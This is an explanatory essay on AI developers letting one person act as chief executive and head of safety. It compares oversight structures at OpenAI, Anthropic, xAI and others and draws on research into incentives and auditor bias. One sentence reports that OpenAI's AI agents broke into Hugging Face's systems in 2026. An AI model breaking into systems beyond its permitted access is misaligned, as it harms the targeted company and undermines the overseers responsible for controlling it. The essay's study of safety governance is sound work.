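# One person as chief executive and head of safety at an AI developer: conflicts of interest, practice in other industries, and independent alternatives

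## What do the two roles involve, and what counts as combining them?

At a company that develops advanced AI models, the two roles are combined when one person both leads the business and oversees safety, by title or in practice. In the clearest case, the chief executive is also the head of safety, so the person who raises the money and sets the release dates also judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Looser forms also count, such as a head of safety who reports only to the chief executive, or one who also runs the research that produces the models.

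Developers still make most of these judgements themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and names who decides. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now makes part of this a legal duty, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the company's compliance document under that law. Even so, company staff run the tests, with some outside help, and company executives make the decision, so it matters how a developer divides that work among them.

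### The two jobs

The chief executive answers to a board of directors for running the business. At a start-up backed by venture capital, investors take seats on the board, which answers to the stockholders, and use it to influence who runs the company, what managers earn and how large the budget is (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Some AI developers have less common structures that commit them to a public purpose, but they too need billions from investors, largely to pay for computing power. Their chief executives have to keep raising money, earn revenue from models, secure and allocate computing power, and choose release dates with competitors' upcoming releases in mind.

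The two jobs overlap most visibly in decisions about computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded with much heavier monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Computing power used for monitoring can't be used to train the next model or serve paying customers, so someone has to decide how to divide it.

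"Head of safety" here means the executive responsible for assessing the risks of a developer's models and for advising or deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, whatever the executive's title. For example, OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness who would develop threat models (concrete accounts of who could do what harm with a model), test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs further safeguards or limits on its release (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI may now be organised differently. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

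The head of safety's power varies. The work in the OpenAI listing feeds into release decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the company's safety framework, has more authority. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and oversees whether safety work gets enough resources. A chief executive therefore removes a stronger check by taking over a post that can veto decisions than by taking over one that only advises.

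### Estimating, accepting and checking a risk

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems. At OpenAI, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), researchers would first train and test such a model in sealed environments with no live internet access. Employees would then start using it for practical work, and finally customers would get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Deciding whether to move a model forward involves three separate acts, which are easy to confuse because the same people may perform them in the same meeting.

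To estimate the risk, evaluators test what the model can do and compare the results with levels the company set in advance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three levels for hacking. A model reaches the middle one if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, and the top one if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Engineers then add safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, and the evaluators estimate how much danger is left, which is called the residual risk. This estimate depends on judgment as well as measurement. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may reveal more later, and says that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly "a holistic judgment".

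Someone then has to accept or refuse the risk on the company's behalf. Suppose the evaluators conclude that, with every safeguard running, the model adds a one in 2,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of a single event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is the scale OpenAI gives as an example of severe harm. Further testing can't show whether that risk is tolerable. That depends on what the release is worth, and to whom, and on who would suffer if the estimate proved wrong. Most of the people who would suffer have no part in the decision.

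OpenAI's written policy separates assessing risk from deciding whether to accept it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership approves or rejects them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the residual risk and also contributes to the decision by advising whether the model is safe enough to deploy, but it does not accept the risk itself.

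The remaining act, called assurance, is to check the work of the estimators and the deciders. This includes establishing whether the evaluators tested the version of the model that the company means to release, whether the executives saw the bad results as well as the good ones, and whether they followed their own framework. These checks differ in depth. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review does not cover whether the decisions were right. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, its overall assessments of the dangers its models pose. When it sends one to external reviewers, they examine the reasoning itself.

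If one person held both posts, staff would still run the tests, but that person would have the final say on what the tests show and on whether the company can accept the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the final determination on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that follow from it can go ahead. If the same person held both of those posts, a Risk Report would still be signed for each post but would reflect only one person's judgement.

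Checking is different because nobody can independently check their own work. When one person holds both roles, the independent check within management is lost. The board can still provide a check, but it relies largely on documents that the same person has approved.

### Conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as revenue or equity, could sway their judgement in carrying out a primary duty, whether or not it does. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of wrongdoing. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from cases involving that company, and stepping aside does not imply that the judge is corrupt.

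Anthropic applies the same reasoning to outsiders. An organisation that reviews its Risk Reports may hold no financial interest in Anthropic, and the same applies to the individual reviewers and anyone above them. Those people also may not have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic can apply this rule without judging a reviewer's character. By the same standard, a chief executive who judges the company's models is about as conflicted as a reviewer could be, because advancing the secondary interest is a large part of the job. Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

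Separating the roles does not remove the conflict of interest. A head of safety who owns company shares also gains from a successful release, and one whose bonus depended solely on avoiding accidents would have a secondary interest in refusing releases. Combining the roles gives the final judgement on safety to the person with the strongest commercial interest in the company, and no colleague has equal standing in safety decisions.

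### Owning a risk and overseeing it

At most companies, being responsible for safety can mean either owning risks or overseeing how they are managed. A risk owner runs an activity and answers for keeping its risks acceptable. The leader of a training run owns the risks of that run, and the chief executive owns those of the whole company. Safety oversight means checking and challenging the risk owner's judgement from a position that does not depend on the activity's success. A chief executive can rightly claim responsibility for safety as a risk owner, but this does not mean that the same person should also oversee it.

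The three lines model, a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors has published in several versions, builds an organisation around this distinction. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies it to AI companies, on the ground that it is not always clear there who is responsible for managing risk. With the hacking model from above, it would work roughly like this:

- The first line consists of the teams that run the risk. They train the model, install the filters, fix faults and prepare the release.
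- A safety or risk department forms the second line. It sets the thresholds, repeats or questions the first line's tests, and can conclude that the filters are not good enough.
- Internal audit is the third line. Some months later the auditors might take a sample of releases, compare the test records with the versions that customers received, look for objections that someone overrode, and report to the board.

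According to the article, the model could expose gaps in a company's coverage of risks and help the board oversee management.

AI developers fit the scheme awkwardly because their safety teams often build the things they judge. According to OpenAI's job listing *Head of Preparedness*, the post holder builds and coordinates safeguards and also guides the interpretation of the test results that inform launch decisions. OpenAI's listing *Safety Program Manager* puts safeguards and deployment decisions within the work of a single team. This is probably because the people who understand a filter well enough to attack it are often those who could have designed it. Still, designing the filter is first-line work and ruling on whether it works is second-line work, so ownership and oversight can be partly mixed well below the chief executive. When the chief executive is also head of safety, one person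 leads both lines, and only the company's internal auditors, if it has any, remain separate.

### Five degrees of combination

Several arrangements fall between full combination and full independence. They differ mainly in the reporting line, meaning who appoints, pays, assesses and can dismiss an officer, and who receives the officer's findings.

| Step | Arrangement | Who can challenge the chief executive's view of a risk |
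|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person holds both roles | Nobody in management with authority over safety |
| 2 | The safety head reports only to the chief executive | The safety head, but only to the chief executive's face |
| 3 | The safety head also runs research | An executive who owns part of the same risk |
| 4 | The safety head has a second reporting line, to the board | The safety head, in front of directors |
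| 5 | The overseer is outside management | Someone whose job does not depend on the chief executive |

The order is rough, and one could reasonably swap steps 2 and 3. A safety head who also runs research may carry more weight in an argument with the chief executive than an officer with no other duties, but has to judge models from their own department. OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Banking regulators call it dual-hatting when a risk officer holds a second executive post, and they largely rule it out.

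At step 4, almost everything depends on the details. A safety head whom only the board can dismiss is a stronger second line than one who may write to the board but whose pay and job the chief executive still controls. A company can also get some of the benefit without a formal line. Anthropic's executives, for example, must send the board the internal feedback on each Risk Report together with their decision, so directors can at least read what internal critics wrote.

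Step 5 covers several kinds of overseer. According to OpenAI (2025), its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside management, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Being further from the chief executive does not necessarily bring more power. People at various points on the scale, or no one at all, may have stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run or release without the chief executive's consent. Anthropic's external reviewers are further from management than any director and can publish their disagreement, but they have no veto.

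A company can also combine the two roles to different degrees for different decisions. Anthropic's executives normally accept risks themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must also approve when the executives' case for going ahead relies on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other developers' models.

Having one person as both chief executive and chair of the board often comes up in the same discussions, but it is a different arrangement. It concerns who supervises the chief executive in general, whereas role combination concerns who judges the models. A safety head's second reporting line is much less useful if it leads to a board that the chief executive chairs. But a company can split the chair from the chief executive and still leave safety entirely to the chief executive. In Fan and Nguyen's account of OpenAI's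 leadership crisis of November 2023, Sam Altman was chief executive and Greg Brockman chaired the board until the directors removed both from those posts; when Altman returned five days later, Bret Taylor became chair.

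## Who holds these roles at the leading AI developers?

News coverage of OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company from October and November 2026 mentions no chief executive who has taken the title of head of safety. Another developer may have made such an appointment without attracting much notice. Similar arrangements are easier to find. Altman ran OpenAI's safety teams until March 2026, and Musk's company reportedly has no safety team that could disagree with him.

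Job titles are a poor guide to who holds these roles. Within a year OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness and lost both a head of safety and its safety transparency lead, David Robinson. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson left after more than three years and argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only once they emerge. None of those three posts carried the final say on a release. It is more useful to ask who assesses a model, who decides whether to release it, who can overrule that decision and who can dismiss the person in charge of safety.

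### OpenAI

OpenAI reduced its chief executive's role in safety in two stages, first on the board and later inside the company. In May 2024, the board created the Safety and Security Committee to advise it on safety, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. He was therefore helping to advise the board on whether his own company's plans were sound. OpenAI reconstituted the committee without him that September.

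Inside the company, Altman kept direct oversight of the safety and security teams for another year and a half. During that time, OpenAI had both an overseer outside management (step 5 on the scale) and a safety operation that answered to the chief executive (step 2). The outside overseer did not remove the conflict of interest. The committee could question a release, but the teams that produced the evidence worked for Altman, who wanted to release the model.

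In March 2026 Altman reportedly gave up direct oversight of the safety teams to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres, which made his role even more commercial. The reported reason was how he wanted to spend his time, not his conflict of interest, and the executives who run safety still work for a company he leads. The change also makes it harder for safety staff to raise objections with Altman, because they now have to get them past at least one other executive first.

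Four months later OpenAI merged safety into research. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both would replace Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety. That executive is Mia Glaese. Two days earlier, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) had reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives, possibly Heidecke, would leave on July 24, and that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. Stan described the merger as the latest of many safety departures and disbanded teams.

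The merger changes who can settle a disagreement about a model. Suppose again that a new model is good at hacking. The researchers who trained it want to release it, but the safety staff think its filters let too much through. With a separate head of safety, two executives argue the matter, and if they can't agree, someone above them hears both sides. In the merged organisation, Glaese can settle it herself because she is responsible for both research and safety. She may understand the model better than a separate head of safety would, but the people above her may never learn about the disagreement.

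They might still learn of it through the Safety Advisory Group, unless OpenAI's rewriting of the Preparedness Framework has closed that route.

It is also unclear who sits between Glaese and Altman in the reporting line. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, relayed a Fortune report on another reorganisation, in November 2026, which moved robotics research to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and applied robotics to Greg Brockman, the president, who leads the applied organisation. If Glaese's teams also belong to Chen's organisation, a safety warning passes through two research executives before it reaches the chief executive. It would arrive at an awkward time because, according to the same report, OpenAI is pursuing another funding round and preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027, and Altman has told employees to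 give up "side quests".

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in the same month as the merger. Constantin recorded OpenAI as saying that the team remains. Both accounts could be partly right if the testers now work in several places but still do the same job. Neither account makes clear whether whoever leads those tests can still bring a bad result to the Safety Advisory Group without a research executive's approval, which matters more for the company's decisions than whether the team still exists.

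All of this makes the Safety and Security Committee more important, because it is the only body outside management with power over releases. It can delay a release, which amounts to stop authority, and Altman no longer has a vote in it. Its members include Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Unlike many company directors, both have the technical background to question a test report. But they depend heavily on results from evaluators who work for the executives under review.

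When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also made commitments about its safety oversight to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These commitments are harder to drop than the terms of a board committee, which the board can rewrite itself. It is unclear how strictly either attorney general would enforce them.

In November 2026 OpenAI brought in more outsiders when staff from four AI safety and research organisations became "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The stated purpose is to give the public a clearer view of how developers evaluate and manage risks. The assessors provide assurance by giving the committee and the public a second source of information, but their announced purpose does not include approving releases.

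### Anthropic

At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the final decision. In October 2024 the company gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since then, apparently most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026, and it is unclear whether Kaplan still holds the post. If he does, Anthropic is at step 3, because the executive who oversees safety also helps run its research.

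That research is central to the business. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning the use of AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A Responsible Scaling Officer who is also chief science officer would therefore have to be willing to hold up his own department's work, even though the company thinks its future depends on it.

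Kaplan's financial interest is also close to Amodei's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, as of September 30, 2026, Kaplan held about 242 million shares and Amodei about 245 million, including certain stock options. If the two men decided jointly, Kaplan would add a second judgement, but he has nearly as much money at stake as Amodei.

Appointing an ordinary employee instead would not remove this conflict of interest. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) cited an estimate that nearly 600 employees each made more than $100 million from their stock options and thousands more made over $1 million. Many of the people who test models probably now have a large stake in the share price.

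A founder in the post has standing that most safety officers lack. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own together, holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, so Kaplan's counts for as much as Amodei's. The chief executive and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have two of the seven votes and can't outvote the other five. A founder who objected to a release would risk much less than an employee, whose career would be at stake, and this is probably the best argument for giving a founder the job. But the seven started the company together in 2021 and may well share blind spots, which clearly weakens the argument.

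#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The main check on Anthropic's founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as well as the stockholders' financial interests. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives them little reason to do so if investors choose them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the standard form. The trust holds special shares, called Class T, that let it elect and remove a majority of the board but carry no right to profits.

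According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, and its arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The trust itself appointed him, so he does not owe the position to Amodei or the shareholders.

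The trust's power is large but indirect. If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was releasing models despite sound objections, they could not dismiss him themselves. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the prospectus gives them power over board seats, not executives. They would have to remove Class T directors, elect others, and rely on the new majority to replace him or order him to stop. The new directors would have some legal protection, since Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. But replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would face the same constraints if they wanted to protect a Responsible Scaling Officer whom the chief executive was trying to remove.

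The trust may not have the last word. The founders' 50.1% does not extend to the Class T seats, so formally the trust's majority is safe from them. Mowshowitz concludes, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters, presumably including this one. If he is right, the trust is protected from outside investors and from the founders acting alone, but not from the founders and employees acting together. That is a serious gap, because a dispute over withholding a valuable model could set the trustees against nearly all the shareholders.

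Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shah's and Bernanke's careers fit that description, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's fits it less well because he co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, as Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment as a trustee. Still, the trust's main power concerns the board, and judging whether a board is doing its job takes different skills from judging whether a hacking test was thorough.

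The role of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in safety decisions has nevertheless grown. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By 2026 the trust had also gained powers over external reviews and marginal-risk decisions.

#### The board below the trust

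At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei, also a senior manager, chairs the board. A safety officer who took a complaint about him to the board would be bringing it to a meeting she leads. She also sits on the committee that handles board nominations. The trust that controls the board exists to keep it independent of commercial pressure. According to Reuters in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee and an executive may help choose directors.

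Two other features of the board reduce the problem. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is lead independent director, which gives a worried officer someone else to approach. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom runs any part of Anthropic. It is unclear whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's can, or only advise the other directors.

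Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. For the foreseeable future, though, the founders, who manage much of the company, have more say than anyone except the trust.

### xAI

SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, acquired his AI company, xAI, and renamed it SpaceXAI in July 2026. On October 4, Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*.

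In February 2026, amid reports that the company had dissolved its safety team, Musk said that safety was everyone's job. Under the three lines model, this makes every employee a risk owner and leaves nobody whose job is to check them. An engineer can still object to a release, but the objection goes up through the managers who are trying to ship the product, and ultimately to Musk. If the reports are accurate, the company is at step 1 in practice, though Musk has never taken the title of head of safety.

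Musk has a deputy who might disagree with him, Michael Nicolls, who is president of the AI division according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. But Nicolls also runs the business, so he is a second risk owner rather than an overseer. It is unclear whether anyone below Musk leads safety work.

The same article, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that Musk ranked revenue per processor above scores on tests of model ability, asked engineers to justify their use of computing resources, and warned that they could lose their jobs for wasting processors. The AI division reportedly brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, partly by renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Safety tests use processors but earn no revenue, so an engineer who wanted a week of computing time to look for dangerous behaviour in a model would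 presumably have to justify the request by a standard that such a test can't meet. The article does not report that Musk has refused a request like this.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have both published safety frameworks, but it is unclear who has the final say under the current versions or who a safety head would answer to. Their ownership at least shows where an appeal could go.

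Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who could hear an appeal if he rejected a safety objection, unlike the chief executive of a stand-alone developer. But those superiors are also responsible for Google's revenue, so they would not be independent judges of the objection.

A safety head would have less room for appeal at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. Giving the safety head a direct line to the board would formally be step 4, but in practice it would be much closer to step 2.

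### The companies on the five-step scale

No company fits one step exactly, because different people within each company make different decisions. Each placement below describes the management arrangement first and then any overseer outside it. Anthropic's placement assumes that Kaplan is still Responsible Scaling Officer.

It is hardest to establish who can dismiss the head of safety. In most companies the chief executive can remove a senior executive unless the board has reserved that decision for itself, and it is unclear whether any of the five boards has done so for the head of safety. The answer could change the step at which a developer is placed. For instance, if only Anthropic's directors could remove its Responsible Scaling Officer, the officer would have much of the protection of step 4 despite also working in research.

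| Company | Closest step | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who can dismiss the safety head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3, with a step 5 committee | Evaluators and the Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | The Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release | Unclear |
| Anthropic | 3, with a step 5 trust | Staff, with outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust in marginal-risk cases | The board, whose majority the trust elects | Unclear |
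| xAI (SpaceXSI) | 1 in practice, if reports are accurate | Product and research teams, apparently | Musk, in the last resort | Nobody in management | Apparently no such post |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Google's senior management, at least in principle | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent, in practice | Unclear |

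## How could holding both roles distort safety decisions?

A chief executive who also judges safety can end up releasing models that someone else would have held back, without lying or meaning to take risks. Commercial goals are easier to measure than safety, so they draw more attention. People also tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Staff may stop bringing bad news to the person who sets the launch date, and they have nobody to appeal to if they disagree with that person's decision. Economists have modelled how measurable goals draw attention away from others, and psychologists have tested working auditors for self-serving judgement, but the claims about staff silence and the lack of appeal rest mostly on reasoning.

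### Measurable goals crowd out safety

A board can count revenue, users and funding every quarter, but not the accidents that good safety work prevented. Suppose, in an invented example, that a careful chief executive runs a 0.5% risk of a severe accident with each release and a careless one runs a 2% risk. After ten releases, the careful one has a 95% chance of having had no severe accident and the careless one has an 82% chance, so a clean record gives the board very little evidence about which of the two it has hired.

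Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what this does to behaviour. In their model an employee divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each result. With two tasks, the employer pays a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each measured result x:

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

An employee responsible for both revenue and safety divides attention between them until a little more attention to either would earn the same. If pay depends heavily on revenue and not at all on safety, a self-interested employee gives safety no attention. Tying pay more closely to safety works badly when the measure of safety is mostly noise, because pay then depends on luck and the employer has to compensate the employee for that risk. The employer can instead tie pay less closely to revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding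 one activity weakens as competing activities get harder to measure, so a flat salary can be best even when output is easy to count. They illustrate this with the argument over paying teachers by test scores, where critics fear that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

A flat salary would do little to change the financial incentives of a founder whose wealth is in company shares. The other remedy is to split the work between two people. In the two-employee version of the model, the employer does best by giving the hardest-to-measure tasks to one person, with weaker incentives, and the easiest-to-measure tasks to the other. By this logic, different people should be responsible for revenue and safety, and little of the head of safety's pay should depend on measured results.

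Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the employer can divide the work freely, but they note that maintaining quality and producing output can't always be separated. Some safety work at an AI developer can't be separated from product work, because the choices that make an AI system useful also affect how dangerous it is. Their model also leaves out checking, since dividing the tasks doesn't change what the employer knows. One of its results is that two people should never share responsibility for a task, but this gives little reason to object to Anthropic's joint decisions. Those decisions are made jointly to get a second opinion, and the model doesn't include that benefit.

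### Reading ambiguous evidence

Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task in 3 attempts out of 20. One person could honestly conclude that the model usually fails, and another that it can do the task. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, which it calls moral seduction.

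In the best direct test, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 working auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010). Half read that the company under review had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those who read that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others (p = 0.037). They also gave more favourable valuations, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

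Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the pressure was also weak, and a real client would probably have had more influence. The auditors had no actual client and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to watch for bias, because the consent form had the word "bias" in its title and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

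In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues had 112 volunteers negotiate the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each side. Afterwards the advisers gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When the experimenters asked how far their role had shifted their valuation, the sellers' advisers said it had raised it by $0.89 million on average and the buyers' advisers said it had lowered it by $0.13 million, which together accounts for about $1 million of the gap.

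It made no significant difference whether the advisers earned a flat fee, a share of the result or the chance of future business. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to someone with a stake influenced private beliefs more than money did. In a third experiment, the buyers and sellers themselves also gave private valuations and were paid for accuracy, but their roles still biased their answers.

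A chief executive who has told investors that the next model will be ready by spring is in much the same position as those sellers when the test results arrive. But the finding also counts against separating the roles while having the head of safety report only to the chief executive. That head of safety would be in a similar position to the advisers, and a flat salary wouldn't be enough to keep their judgement independent.

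The bias probably runs in the same direction in AI, since the evidence about a model is at least as open to interpretation as a company's accounts. Its size may differ, because the volunteers in the negotiation knew little about valuing companies and had a few dollars at stake, whereas a chief executive knows the models well and would face serious consequences after an accident.

### Staff keep bad news to themselves

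An evaluator might see an odd test result and think there is a 30% chance that it points to a real problem. Reporting it would delay the launch and annoy the person who decides on promotions. Keeping quiet hurts the evaluator only if the problem turns out to be real and someone traces it back to them. Even a chief executive who sincerely wants to hear bad news has trouble changing these incentives, because staff hear the same person announce the release date.

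When staff hold back concerns, the chief executive can mistake their silence for evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw that staff notice. If staff always report such flaws, silence means that the model doesn't have one. If they report only half, a model that nobody has complained about still has about a 5% chance of having one. A chief executive who believes that everyone speaks up will assume the chance is zero.

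The negotiation experiment offers some indirect evidence. Advisers could endorse their own side's opening valuation or suggest changes to it. Going by the percentages Moore and colleagues report, only about one adviser in eight recommended a more moderate figure, and most of those who suggested changes urged a more extreme one. However, the advisers who depended on their principal's goodwill for future business were the least likely to endorse the valuation outright (17%, against about half of the others), which is hard to explain if advisers were simply afraid to disagree. Their job was also to help someone bargain, whereas a safety evaluator's job is to find problems. The experiment makes it plausible that staff lean towards the view of the person they answer to, but it can't show how often they would hide a dangerous result.

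### Nobody left to appeal to

An appeal is useful because someone who didn't make the decision reviews it. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model is good at hacking, and the head of safety wrongly dismisses the warning. If the head of safety is a separate person, the evaluator can appeal to the chief executive. If the chief executive holds both roles, the evaluator can only ask the same person to reconsider. By then the chief executive may also have defended the decision in public, and Moore and colleagues note that people tend to adjust their beliefs to match positions they have already taken.

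The evaluator could still go to the directors, a regulator or the press. But those steps are far more drastic than asking another executive to take a look, so people will probably take them only when they are very sure, and many useful warnings come from people who are less certain. Losing the option to ask another executive therefore does the most harm in borderline cases, where a second opinion would have helped most.

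### Who bears the cost of an accident

Even an unbiased decision-maker can approve a release that does more harm than good if they count only the company's losses. In an invented example, a release gains the company 100 but has a 2% chance of leading to a severe accident that costs 10,000. The company bears 500 of that cost, and outsiders bear the rest.

| | The company alone | Everyone together |
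|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of an accident | 500 | 10,000 |
| Expected cost at 2% | 10 | 200 |
| Expected result | +90 | −100 |
| Break-even probability of an accident | 20% | 1% |

The break-even probability of an accident is the gain from the release divided by the loss from an accident, which is 20% for the company (100/500) and 1% for everyone together (100/10,000). At any probability between 1% and 20%, the company gains on average from the release, but everyone together is worse off.

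Suppose the company appoints a separate officer and tells that officer to protect the company. The officer estimates the risk at 2%, sees an expected gain of 90 and approves the release, as the chief executive would have done. Nobody has misread the evidence or suppressed a warning. If the chief executive had optimistically put the risk at 1%, correcting the estimate would have changed nothing, because both figures are far below 20%. Appointing a separate officer would not change the decision unless the officer were also instructed to count the harm to outsiders. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows such instructions.

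Making the company pay for more of the damage would also narrow the gap. At a 2% risk, refusing the release would be in the company's own interest only if it had to pay more than 5,000 of the 10,000, and a company worth less than 5,000 couldn't pay that much.

The example leaves out what customers gain. If the release were worth another 150 to them, everyone together would come out 50 ahead, and the overall break-even probability would rise to 2.5%. Nobody knows the real figures for an advanced model, least of all the probability. But the company's break-even probability will be higher than the overall one wherever outsiders would bear most of the damage and the company keeps most of the gain.

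### What a second judge adds and what it costs

Separating the roles does help when the problem is error. Suppose a single judge misses a real danger 20% of the time and wrongly blocks 10% of safe releases. The company then adds an equally good second judge, and either can block a release.

Suppose two judges each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time (20% of 20%). In practice their mistakes will overlap. If q is each judge's chance of missing a danger and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both miss it is q² + r·q(1−q). With q at 20%, that comes to 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1, the same as with one judge.

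| | One judge | Two independent judges | Two judges, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers missed | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Safe releases wrongly blocked | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |

Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe releases, as the bottom row shows. If two independent judges each approve 90% of safe releases, both will approve only 81% of them.

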